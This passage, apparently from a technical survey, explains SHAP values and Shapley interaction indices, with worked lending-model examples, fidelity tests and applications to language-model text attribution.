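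Conditional values also depend on which features are listed. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one feature changes the values of the others. With the coalition values of lending model B, debt and employment each get 20. If employment is listed twice, once in years and once in months, debt gets about 26.7 and each version of employment gets about 6.7, even though the predictions haven't changed.

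A different weakness of interventional values is that they rely on predictions for people who do not exist. In the example above, the program had to run model A on applicants with high debt and long employment, and there were none. A model's output for such inputs may be close to arbitrary, because its training did not constrain it. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who exploited this by building models that discriminated on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones, so the SHAP values made the models look fair.

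Researchers disagree about which version to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional ones for risk management. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the application. The interventional version seems better for a letter that tells an applicant how the lender's model works. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that interventional values recover the curves of any model without interactions, even if the features are correlated, whereas conditional values need independent features to do so.

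Correlated features can also make SHAP rankings unstable, even when the features don't interact. Income and debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, so a model can rely on either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that across 20 retrainings with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the ratio first the other half. Each set of SHAP values may describe its own model well, but an applicant could still get a different main reason for the decision after a routine retraining.

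It is also a mistake to read a SHAP table as a description of the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or a similar method called LIME, and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. An interventional value function doesn't justify such conclusions, because it changes the model's inputs, not people's circumstances. It also doesn't distinguish the three lending models. Their tables are identical even though their coalition values are computed from a single reference applicant and so don't depend on correlations between features.

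## How far additive attributions miss in practice

The three lending models have the same SHAP table, but one extra run with low debt tells them apart. To test how well SHAP tables describe real models, researchers need a version of this check that works for many features and thousands of predictions. Several exist, but some of the most common can't detect an interaction that the table leaves out.

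### Testing the lending table

The most direct test is to reset one feature to its baseline value and compare the change in the output with the feature's SHAP value. For debt, this shows that the table's 20 points are right for model A, too few for model B and too many for model C. The test takes only one run per feature, but it doesn't measure the effect of changing several features together, and there are usually too many combinations to try them all.

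Deletion and insertion tests look similar but measure only how well the SHAP values rank the features. In a deletion test, the tester resets the features one at a time, starting with the most important, and plots the output after each step. A good ranking makes the output drop early, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the features in the same order, so a large area is good.

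Debt and employment have equal attributions, so deleting them in either order gives the same curve. As they are deleted, the predicted risk goes from 50% to 30% to 10% in model A, from 50% to 10% to 10% in model B, and from 50% to 50% to 10% in model C. The table gets its best deletion score on model B and its best insertion score on model C, although it misdescribes both models. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, use the area between the insertion and deletion curves to judge explanations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For the lending table, that area is zero in all three models. Such tests can reveal a missing interaction only indirectly, when a rival explanation that includes interactions picks a more influential set of features to remove.

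Infidelity does use the size of the SHAP values. The tester changes random sets of features and compares the sum of their SHAP values with the actual change in the output. The score is the average squared difference. In models B and C, resetting either feature alone gives an error of 20 points, while resetting both gives none. The score therefore depends on which changes the tester tries, and doesn't show whether the interaction is positive or negative.

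Infidelity also has the more basic problem that it can miss effects attached to the wrong feature values. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, deliberately damaged explanations to test which metrics would detect the damage. Infidelity did not detect it when they shuffled a feature's effects among its values, so that the effect of a high income might end up attached to a low one.

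The last test asks how much of the variation in the output an additive reconstruction recovers. The tester masks random sets of features, predicts each output by adding the SHAP values of the remaining features to the baseline, and computes

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared prediction errors}}{\text{sum of squared deviations of the outputs from their mean}}$$

An R² of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an R² below 0 means the reconstruction is worse than always guessing the mean. For model B, the four outputs relative to the baseline are 0, 0, 0 and 40, while the table implies 0, 20, 20 and 40. The squared errors sum to 800 and the squared deviations from the mean sum to 1,200, so R² is 1/3.

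| Test of the shared SHAP table | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk when debt is reset (SHAP value: 20) | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Area under the insertion curve (higher is better) | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Infidelity over the three possible resets | 0 | 267 | 267 |
| R² of the SHAP values | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| R² of the best additive fit | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

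The last two rows differ because SHAP values must match both the baseline and the full prediction exactly. The best additive fit also gives each feature 20 points, but it starts 10 points lower in model B and 10 points higher in model C, which spreads its errors evenly. It still misses a third of the variance, and only that third is due to the interaction. SHAP misses more because it isn't designed to reconstruct the outputs for partial inputs.

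The difference between SHAP's R² and the best additive fit's R² matters more as interactions involve more features. Suppose the risk rises by 60 points only if an applicant has three problems at once. Each problem gets a SHAP value of 20, and SHAP's R² is about −0.9, although the best additive fit reaches 0.43. A low R² for SHAP alone is therefore weak evidence about how strongly features interact. How far the best additive fit's R² falls below 1 is much better evidence.

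### Known-answer tests, and who decides the answer

Another approach is to build a model from a known formula and check whether the explanation recovers it. The formula has to describe the model being explained, not just the data. Several models can predict the same data equally well while relying on different features, so *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each synthetic dataset with a handcrafted model. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) runs its tests on both the true function and models trained on noisy samples from it, because a trained model can contain interactions that the true function lacks. Explaining a model also differs from explaining a prediction. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises earlier tests that supply one set of importances for the whole model, which can't serve as the right answer for a single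 prediction.

Even when a model's formula is known, the correct attribution for an interacting feature isn't obvious. If the model multiplies debt by employment, the formula gives one number for the product but doesn't determine how much of it to attribute to debt.

The largest early benchmark among those discussed here avoids this question. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 synthetic models, each a sum of terms that use one or more features. The true contribution of a term is its value for the case at hand. When a term uses several features, their method adds up the SHAP values of those features and compares the sum with the value of the term. If terms share features, it groups them and compares the totals. One of their sample formulas is

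$$F(x) = x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1 x_4) + \frac{x_4}{x_1}$$

The last two terms link the two features, so the only possible comparison is between the sum of their SHAP values and the value of the whole formula.

Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with "a nuanced 'no'". The error grew for all five explanation methods as the models had more features, more interactions, and interactions among more features at once, though SHAP did best.

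This test can't show that interactions make SHAP tables wrong. All three lending models would pass it perfectly, because 20 plus 20 is 40 in each. More generally, if features interact only within a group, exact interventional SHAP values for the group always sum to the group's contribution minus its average, and the benchmark adds the average back. SHAP's growing error therefore probably comes from estimating the values rather than from giving each feature only one number. This reading fits the results on real tabular data, where SHAP's error, measured as a cosine distance, was at most 0.003 for housing prices, reoffending and credit risk.

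Selbæk and Hammer warn about a more extreme version of the same mistake. A tester might try to predict the output for a new case by averaging the SHAP totals of similar cases. The efficiency property fixes those totals, so invented SHAP values with the same totals would get the same score.

Their own test avoids this by keeping the features separate. For each feature, they build a curve by averaging the SHAP values of people with similar values of that feature. They then add up the curves and measure how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on held-out data. They fit only a constant, so the score comes from the explanation. They ran the test on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs with four kinds of model, and compared SHAP with partial dependence curves, which plot the average prediction for each value of a feature. SHAP scored slightly lower when the features were independent,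 but higher on the real data, where features are correlated.

This test can detect missing interactions, because no sum of one-feature curves can reproduce them. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible additive summary, and everything it misses is interaction. That guarantee does not hold when features are correlated. On the real datasets, 48% of the scores for the other methods exceeded the supposed maximum, so any figure for the "additive share" of a model trained on real data is approximate.

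### How common interactions are in models of tabular data

In 2020, Gosiewska and Biecek tried to count how often additive explanations might mislead. They trained four models on each of 28 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. One was a random forest, and the other three were boosted tree models with trees up to one, two and three splits deep. They then explained 50 predictions per model, 5,600 in total, using a method that can report a pair of features as a single item.

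Their method measures each feature's separate effect and each pair's interaction, then ranks them all by size. It reports a pair only if the interaction is larger than the separate effects of both features, which is a demanding threshold.

According to the paper's text, about 71% of the explanations contained interactions. The paper's own tables don't support this figure. Adding up their entries gives the following:

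| Model | Explanations with at least one interaction |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 51% |
| Boosted trees, up to three splits | 46% |
| Boosted trees, up to two splits | 33% |
| Boosted trees, one split (additive) | 15% |
| All four models | 36% |

The 15% for the additive model must be false alarms, because trees with a single split can't combine features. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these to correlations in the data. Some of the detections for the other models are probably false alarms too. On the German credit data, which several studies of narratives also use, the method found interactions in 14 of the 50 random forest explanations and in none for the additive model.

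Strong pairwise interactions are common but far from universal. The benchmark doesn't measure how wrong the additive table would be in each case, and an interaction larger than two tiny effects may still be tiny.

More recent studies measure how large the interactions are, and the results are better for SHAP. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) splits the predictions of its models on 35 regression tasks into one-feature effects, pairwise interactions and everything else. The median shares of the variance are 95% for one-feature effects, 5.7% for pairwise interactions and 0.8% for the rest. These medians come from different tasks, so they don't have to sum to 100%. *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) reports that pairwise interactions explain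 less than 5% of the variance in the predictions of its neural network, which estimates how much sunlight snow reflects.

Simple models are also often accurate enough to replace complex ones. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) compares explainable boosting machines, which add up one-feature curves and some pairwise terms, with XGBoost, a popular tree-based black box. On its regression datasets, the explainable boosting machines ranked higher on average. This supports the view that tabular problems rarely need complicated interactions, but it doesn't show that interactions are unnecessary, because these machines include pairwise terms.

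A SHAP table describes a nearly additive model well. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that it can also describe a model well in one region of the data even if it fails elsewhere. A lender could check this by seeing whether the SHAP value of debt stays about the same among similar applicants who differ in their other features.

Interactions that account for a small share of the variance can still matter a great deal for accuracy. In the study of 35 regression tasks, removing all interactions among three or more features raised the prediction error by a median of only 4.1%, but the error rose about 21-fold on a task about video-game frame rates, about 13-fold on one about video transcoding, and fivefold on one about verifying auctions. Presumably the full models had so little error on these tasks that even a small increase was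 large in comparison.

Second, the share depends on who is in the data. In lending model B, only the combination of high debt and short employment raises the risk. If half of applicants have high debt and half have short employment, independently of each other, the best additive summary recovers 67% of the variance. If 90% have each problem, it recovers 95%, about the same as the median in the study of 35 tasks. The model is the same in both cases, and an applicant with both problems, compared with the same reference applicant, still gets SHAP values of 20 and 20, even though low debt alone would remove all 40 points of risk. A high additive share means that a set of curves for the whole population would describe the model well, but one applicant's table may still be a poor guide to what would change their prediction.

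### When the model being explained is a language model

The model being explained can also be a language model, with words or sentences as the features, and there is much better reason to expect strong interactions here. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, but these scores don't show that the two words are positive only as a pair.

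SPEX searches for a small set of important interactions by masking many combinations of words and recording the model's output. Kang and colleagues tested it on a small sentiment classifier with film reviews, and on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. They measured R² on 10,000 random maskings of each text. The best additive fit in the table below uses Banzhaf values, which resemble Shapley values but give every coalition the same weight.

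| Text | SHAP | Best additive fit | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | −17.31 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | −5.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | −1.09 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | −0.31 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

SHAP does very badly in the table, but Kang and colleagues call its decline on longer texts unsurprising, since Shapley values aren't meant to reconstruct the output for every masking. The fair comparison is between the last two columns, where SPEX always does better, by a lot on short question-answering texts and by very little on some long ones.

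An 11-word review has only 2,048 possible maskings, and SPEX had a budget of about 16,000 queries, so it could test practically all of them. The additive fit's score of 0.84 for short reviews is therefore close to a direct measurement, and the share of interactions is about 16%. For short HotpotQA texts the share is about 62%, which makes sense because those questions require combining facts from several sentences. However, a random masking removes about half of the text, so all these scores reflect how the models handle mangled input as well as how they read normal sentences.

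*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that a shortage of data does not fully explain why additive fits score lower. Its method needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX, and across four datasets it reconstructed the outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a standard additive fit. As the number of maskings increased, LASSO levelled off while ProxySPEX kept improving. The features ProxySPEX identified as most important also changed the output more when removed.

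Better reconstruction makes explanations harder to read. SPEX used about 370 terms on average for reviews of 8 to 15 words, and both teams say that people find interactions hard to interpret. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions are enough to match a language model's output closely on masked inputs. Their method considers 16,384 possible interactions for a question and answer options with 13 words in total, so even 3% is about 490 interactions.

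The interactions can be unstable too. Qin and colleagues made trivial changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important interactions changed sign or changed size by more than a factor of two. An explanation that includes interactions may therefore be accurate for one prompt but not for a nearly identical one.

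Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP on internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small. They obtained these features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a film review's sentiment from the features, and computed SHAP values for the probes. Then they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how far this pushed the model towards the word "wonderful" and away from "awful".

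The size of the SHAP values agreed moderately with the size of these effects, with rank correlations of 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. Their direction hardly agreed, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither significantly different from zero.

This is a poor result for SHAP, but it doesn't isolate the effect of interactions. The linear probe has no interactions, and its SHAP values did no better on direction. Also, the SHAP values describe the probes, while the interventions changed GPT-2 itself, which may use the features differently.

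Averaging is probably another cause. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP values are positive on one side of its average and negative on the other, so averaging them over many sentences largely cancels them out. The linear probe's raw weights, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects. SHAP values for individual sentences also did better than the averages in a related test, but their correlations with direction were only about 0.09 to 0.14.

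## Interaction indices and how they differ

An interaction index assigns numbers to groups of features as well as to single features, so its table has entries for joint effects, which a SHAP table lacks. In lending models A, B and C, the pair of debt and employment gets 0, +40 and −40 respectively, so one applicant's table is enough to distinguish the models.

When a model has only two features, there is little disagreement about how to measure their interaction. For models with three or more, researchers have proposed several indices, which can give the same pair of features in the same model a positive value, a negative value or zero.

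### Measuring what a group adds

All the indices start from the discrete derivative. For features i and j, and a coalition T of other features, it is

$$\delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

If T is empty, this is the interaction from the lending example. If T contains other features, it is the interaction between i and j once those features are known, which may be quite different. For a group S of any size, the formula alternates signs over all the subsets L of S:

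$$\delta_S(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L)$$

With T empty, this gives the separate contributions m(S) that add up to the prediction. The full list of these contributions describes the coalition values completely, but it is too long to be readable. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) explains one prediction of bicycle rentals from ten features, for which the full list has 751 non-zero entries. Most indices therefore stop at a maximum group size, usually two, and differ mainly in where they put the effects of larger groups.

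A good test case is the earlier model in which the risk rises only if an applicant has three problems at once. Suppose these are high debt, short employment and a recent missed payment, and together they raise the risk from 10% to 70%. To keep the fractions simple, let v be 1 when all three features are known and 0 for every smaller coalition, so that 1 stands for 60 percentage points. Each feature's SHAP value of 20 points is then 1/3.

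The discrete derivative for debt and employment is 0 if the missed payment is unknown and 1 if it is known. An index that only goes up to pairs has to reduce these two values to a single number.

### The Shapley interaction index

The oldest of these indices averages the discrete derivative over coalitions, much as the Shapley value averages marginal contributions:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\;\delta_S(T)$$

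The weights come from fusing the members of S into one player, putting all the players in random order, and taking the discrete derivative at the set of players that come before the fused one. In the test case, the missed payment comes before the fused pair in half of the orders, so each pair gets 1/2.

Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived the index from axioms. Three of them extend conditions on the Shapley value:

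- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.
- **Symmetry:** features that contribute identically to every coalition get identical scores.
- **Dummy:** a feature that always adds the same amount gets that amount, and every larger group containing it gets zero.

Many indices satisfy these axioms, so they added a recursive axiom. For a pair such as debt and employment, it requires the interaction to equal the SHAP value of debt when employment is always known, minus the SHAP value of debt when employment is never known. In the test case, debt gets 1/2 if employment is always known, because debt and the missed payment then share the rise equally. Debt gets 0 if employment is never known, so the interaction is again 1/2.

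This is a sensible definition of an interaction, but the scores don't sum to the change in output. Single features keep their SHAP values, which already account for the whole prediction, and the pair scores are added to them. In the test case, three features at 1/3 and three pairs at 1/2 sum to 2.5, although the output rose by only 1. The excess grows with the number of interacting features. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) shows that if the output requires all n features, the pair scores alone sum to n/2, which is 5.5 times the actual effect when there are eleven features.

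### SHAP interaction values and n-Shapley values

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, wanted to show separate and joint effects side by side, and fixed the sum by arranging the scores in a matrix. Each pair's interaction is split equally between two cells, and the diagonal cell holds whatever is left of the feature's SHAP value:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, I(\{i,j\}), \qquad \Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{ij}$$

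Every row then sums to a SHAP value, and the whole matrix sums to the prediction minus the baseline. In lending model B, the diagonal cells are 0 and the two off-diagonal cells are 20 each, as a reader would hope.

In the test case, each off-diagonal cell is 1/4 of the rise in predicted risk, so each diagonal cell is 1/3 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/6, or −10 points. Lundberg and colleagues call the diagonal entry the feature's main effect. High debt therefore has a negative main effect, even though it never lowers the predicted risk in this model, whatever else is known about the applicant. The diagonal cells are negative because the three pairs together receive 1.5 times the actual rise, and all the cells must sum to the actual rise.

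Dhamdhere and colleagues noticed this in a similar model, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 otherwise. They print the main effect as 1 − c/3, which would be negative when c exceeds 3. Their formula actually gives 1 − c/6, which is negative only when c exceeds 6, but the objection still holds.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) says that SHAP interaction values have uniqueness guarantees similar to those of SHAP values. These guarantees hold only if one accepts the recursive axiom, which does not establish whether the diagonal makes sense as a main effect.

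Bordt and von Luxburg extend the construction to groups of any size k. Their n-Shapley values start from the SHAP values and add larger groups one size at a time:

$$\Phi^{k}_S = \begin{cases} I(S) & \text{if } |S| = k \\[4pt] \Phi^{k-1}_S + B_{k-|S|} \displaystyle\sum_{\substack{K \subseteq N \setminus S \\ |K| = k-|S|}} I(S \cup K) & \text{if } |S| < k \end{cases}$$

The B's are the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence that includes B₁ = −1/2 and B₂ = 1/6. These coefficients keep the total equal to the prediction. For k = 2, the test case gives each feature 1/3 − ½ × (½ + ½) = −1/6 and each pair 1/2. These values match the SHAP interaction values when each pair's two cells are added together.

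The corrections are complete at k = 3, where each feature gets −1/6 + 1/6 = 0, each pair gets 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, and the group of three gets 1. The negative main effect appears at k = 2 because the corrections are still incomplete.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues replaced the recursive axiom with efficiency, which requires the scores of all groups up to the maximum size to sum to v(N). Efficiency doesn't single out one index either, so they added an interaction distribution axiom. Under this axiom, if an output needs every member of a group, smaller groups inside it get no credit unless they are of the maximum size.

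For a maximum size of two, the index is

$$\text{feature } i:\; v(\{i\}), \qquad \text{pair } ij:\; \frac{2}{n} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1} \delta_{ij}(T)$$

A single feature's score is the effect of changing it alone from the baseline. A pair's score is its average discrete derivative over random orderings of all the features, with the two members placed separately rather than fused. In each ordering, the derivative is taken with only the features that come before both members present. In the test case, the missed payment comes before both debt and employment in a third of the orderings, so that pair gets 1/3, as do the other two pairs. Each single feature gets 0, so the scores sum to 1.

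The Shapley-Taylor index gets the "Taylor" in its name from the Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point using its derivatives there. The index's scores for smaller groups of features correspond to derivatives at the baseline, and the largest groups share the remainder.

Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the index to a neural network that classifies film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the word pair that captures the negation accounts for 0.778 of the total change in the output.

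### Faith-Shap as a curve-fitting problem

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that the Shapley-Taylor score for a single feature ignores every coalition except the empty one. They start from a different property of Shapley values. If we approximate v(S) by adding one number for each feature in S, and weight the errors in a particular way, the best-fitting numbers are the Shapley values. Faith-Shap solves the same problem with numbers for groups as well:

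$$\min_{E} \sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subsetneq N} \mu(S) \Bigl[\, v(S) - \sum_{\substack{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S \\ |T| \le k}} E(T) \Bigr]^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The fit must also be exact for the full coalition, so the scores satisfy efficiency. The weights are largest for coalitions with very few or nearly all features. With eleven features, a coalition of one gets 126 times the weight of a coalition of five.

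The test case can be solved by hand. By symmetry, every feature gets the same score a and every pair the same score b. The fit must be exact when all three features are present, so 3a + 3b = 1. The true output is 0 for any single feature or pair, while the approximation gives a for a single feature and 2a + b for a pair. With three features, these coalitions all have equal weight, so the best fit minimises a² + (2a + b)². Substituting b = 1/3 − a gives a = −1/6 and b = 1/2.

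Second-order Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values always agree for three features, but they can differ when more features interact. If the output requires all eleven features, for example, each feature's individual score is about −0.41 under n-Shapley and −0.14 under Faith-Shap.

Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index in a certain class that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. The class consists of indices that minimise a weighted squared error of this kind, with positive weights that are finite for every coalition except the empty and full ones. The Shapley-Taylor index and n-Shapley values also satisfy all four axioms, but they fall outside the class. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer Faith-Shap only for someone who already wants a least-squares fit.

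### The same applicant under every index

For groups of at most two, the test case comes out as follows.

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 1/3 | none | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| SHAP interaction values | −1/6 (diagonal) | 1/4 in each of two cells | 1 |
| n-Shapley values, second order | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
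| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

A loan officer who reads one of these tables literally will estimate other applicants' risk by adding up the scores that apply to each one. The next table shows these estimates and their R² over all eight coalitions.

| | One problem | Two problems | All three | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual predicted risk | 10% | 10% | 70% | |
| SHAP values | 30% | 50% | 70% | −0.9 |
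| Shapley-Taylor | 10% | 30% | 70% | 0.62 |
| Faith-Shap and second-order n-Shapley | 0% | 20% | 70% | 0.81 |

Pair scores help a great deal, even though the model has no pairwise effects when the third feature is at its baseline. Faith-Shap has the smallest total error because it spreads the error evenly, but its scores imply that an applicant with one problem is safer than an applicant with none, which is false and would look odd in a letter. Shapley-Taylor is exact for applicants with one problem, and all its errors are for applicants with two.

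### Why axioms don't settle the choice

*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) calls the definition of a unique Shapley interaction index an open research question. *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (November 2026) still lists the main candidates side by side.

Each camp finds its own extra axiom natural and supports it with examples in which the rival index gives a strange answer. Tsai and colleagues use the example of a team of eleven people. A person working alone achieves nothing, while two or more people achieve one unit each, minus a penalty p for every pair because some pairs don't cooperate. For p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the formula. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, as though people worked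 better in pairs. For p = 0.2, the full team's output is zero, and so is every Shapley-Taylor score.

Whether that counts against Shapley-Taylor depends on what we want to know. If the question is what one person achieves alone, the right answer is 0, not 0.95. Tsai and colleagues say they want scores to reflect larger teams as well, which is a reasonable preference but not one an axiom can prove.

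Shapley-Taylor scores for single features are easier to explain in a letter to a loan applicant than main effects are. "Your high debt alone did not raise your predicted risk" is a true sentence about the model, and no equally simple true sentence expresses a main effect of −10 points. The Shapley-Taylor pair scores are harder to put into words, since "high debt and short employment together added 20 points" is false in the test case.

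Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give identical scores if the model has no interactions among more features than the maximum group size. If the value function is conditional, the features must also be independent, as with SHAP values. In the study of 35 regression tasks, interactions among three or more features usually explained very little of the variance. If that is typical, the choice of index will rarely matter much for tabular models, though it could matter for individual applicants whose predictions involve those interactions.

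Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, show that the pairwise tables are consistent with the SHAP table but more detailed. A feature's SHAP value equals its own score plus half the sum of the scores of the pairs that include it. In the test case, this gives ⅓ for every index: 0 + ½ × (⅓ + ⅓) for Shapley-Taylor and −1/6 + ½ × (½ + ½) for the others.

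They also point out that a pair score has no direction, so it can't show whether debt changed the effect of employment or the reverse. Their method measures how much the presence of one feature changes another feature's attribution. The two directions differ for some attribution methods that use a network's gradients, but for SHAP values they are always equal, each being half of the Shapley-Taylor score. If a narrator writes that one feature "builds on" another, none of these indices supports that direction.

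The value function, which defines the model's output when only some features are known, has to be chosen before the index, and it can change the size of the interaction. Lundberg and colleagues use a toy disease model whose output is 80 if a patient has both fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. A quarter of patients have both, so the average output is 20. If SHAP averages over unknown features, knowing about either symptom alone raises the expected output to 40, so for a patient with both, the main effects are 20 each and the interaction is 20. With the same model and index but a healthy patient as the baseline, the main effects are 0 and the interaction is 80.

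### Larger groups still blur

Indices that stop at pairs have the same weakness as SHAP, but for interactions among three or more features. Bordt and von Luxburg note that different models can share the same n-Shapley values whenever the maximum group size is smaller than the number of features. Enouen and Liu extend their exact condition to larger groups, showing that Faith-Shap with groups of up to k features is enough to answer every question about a set of models if and only if those models have no interactions among more than k features.

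A small change to the test case shows how much can get lost. Suppose the risk rises to 70% once an applicant has any two of the three problems. Fixing one problem would help an applicant with all three under the original model, but not under this one.

| | All three needed | Any two are enough |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 20 per feature | 20 per feature |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 per feature, 20 per pair | 0 per feature, 20 per pair |
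| Faith-Shap | −10 per feature, 30 per pair | 20 per feature, 0 per pair |

The Shapley-Taylor tables are identical for the two models. Faith-Shap gives the two models different scores, but it makes the second look purely additive, even though no single problem has any effect alone in that model. A positive interaction score is usually read as synergy and a negative one as redundancy, as *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) does for the Shapley interaction index. But a score of zero can mean that both are present, as in the second model, where debt and employment reinforce each other if the missed payment is unknown and duplicate each other if it is known, and the two effects cancel out in the average.

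Scoring larger groups of features removes the blur but makes the table longer. With eleven features, there are 66 scores for groups of up to two, 231 for groups of up to three, and 2,047 for all groups. The LLM narrators described so far receive three or four rows.

However, large interactions don't always make a model hard to explain. Bordt and von Luxburg found very high degrees of interaction in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by looking up the most similar known cases. A person can understand its decision by looking at those cases, without any table of scores.

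### Estimating the scores

Computing any of these indices directly takes up to 2ⁿ coalition values. Lundberg and colleagues give a faster method for tree models, which obtains each row of the interaction matrix by running their fast SHAP algorithm twice, once with that row's feature fixed as known and once as unknown. They report 0.08 seconds for the SHAP values of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features, so the full matrix should take roughly 16 seconds. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) computes the same index differently. It includes each of the other features with probability p, computes the expected discrete derivative, and integrates the result over p from 0 to 1.

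For other models, programs have to sample coalitions. Older methods drew random orders of the features, which is wasteful because an order of eleven features has only ten adjacent pairs, and the sampler for the Shapley interaction index can use only those ten of the 55 pairs. Fumagalli and colleagues rewrote the formula so that every model run counts towards every group. For a pair, the model's output on a sampled coalition is added if the coalition contains both features or neither, and subtracted if it contains exactly one. Each output is multiplied by a weight that depends on the coalition's size.

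SHAP-IQ works for every index that satisfies the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms. Its estimates are right on average and converge slowly on the true scores. Halving the error takes about four times as many model runs.

*shapiq* (2024) describes an open-source Python package that collects such algorithms for Shapley values and interactions of any size. According to the package's documentation (*What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*), explanations become harder to read as users request more interactions.

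In May 2026, Thies and colleagues released ProxySHAP, which is more economical with model runs. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a sample of coalitions.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the output from the list of known features, and compute the interactions of these trees exactly.
3. Optionally, estimate the interactions in the trees' errors by sampling, and add them as a correction.

Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than earlier methods, often by orders of magnitude, and it scales to more than 1,000 features. In many of the tabular tests, the models being explained were boosted trees. This probably helped ProxySHAP, which fits boosted trees itself, but it also did well on neural networks.

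With the correction, the scores converge on the correct values as the program samples more coalitions, but the sampling noise grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the groups. Uncorrected scores describe the substitute trees and may stay slightly wrong however many coalitions the program samples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for models with fewer than 30 features, which includes most credit models in the narrative studies.

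Some shortcuts can hide the interactions that users are looking for. For long texts, Dhamdhere and colleagues first picked the words with high individual scores, then looked for interactions only among those. Two words whose separate and joint effects cancel would have low individual scores, so this method would miss their interaction.

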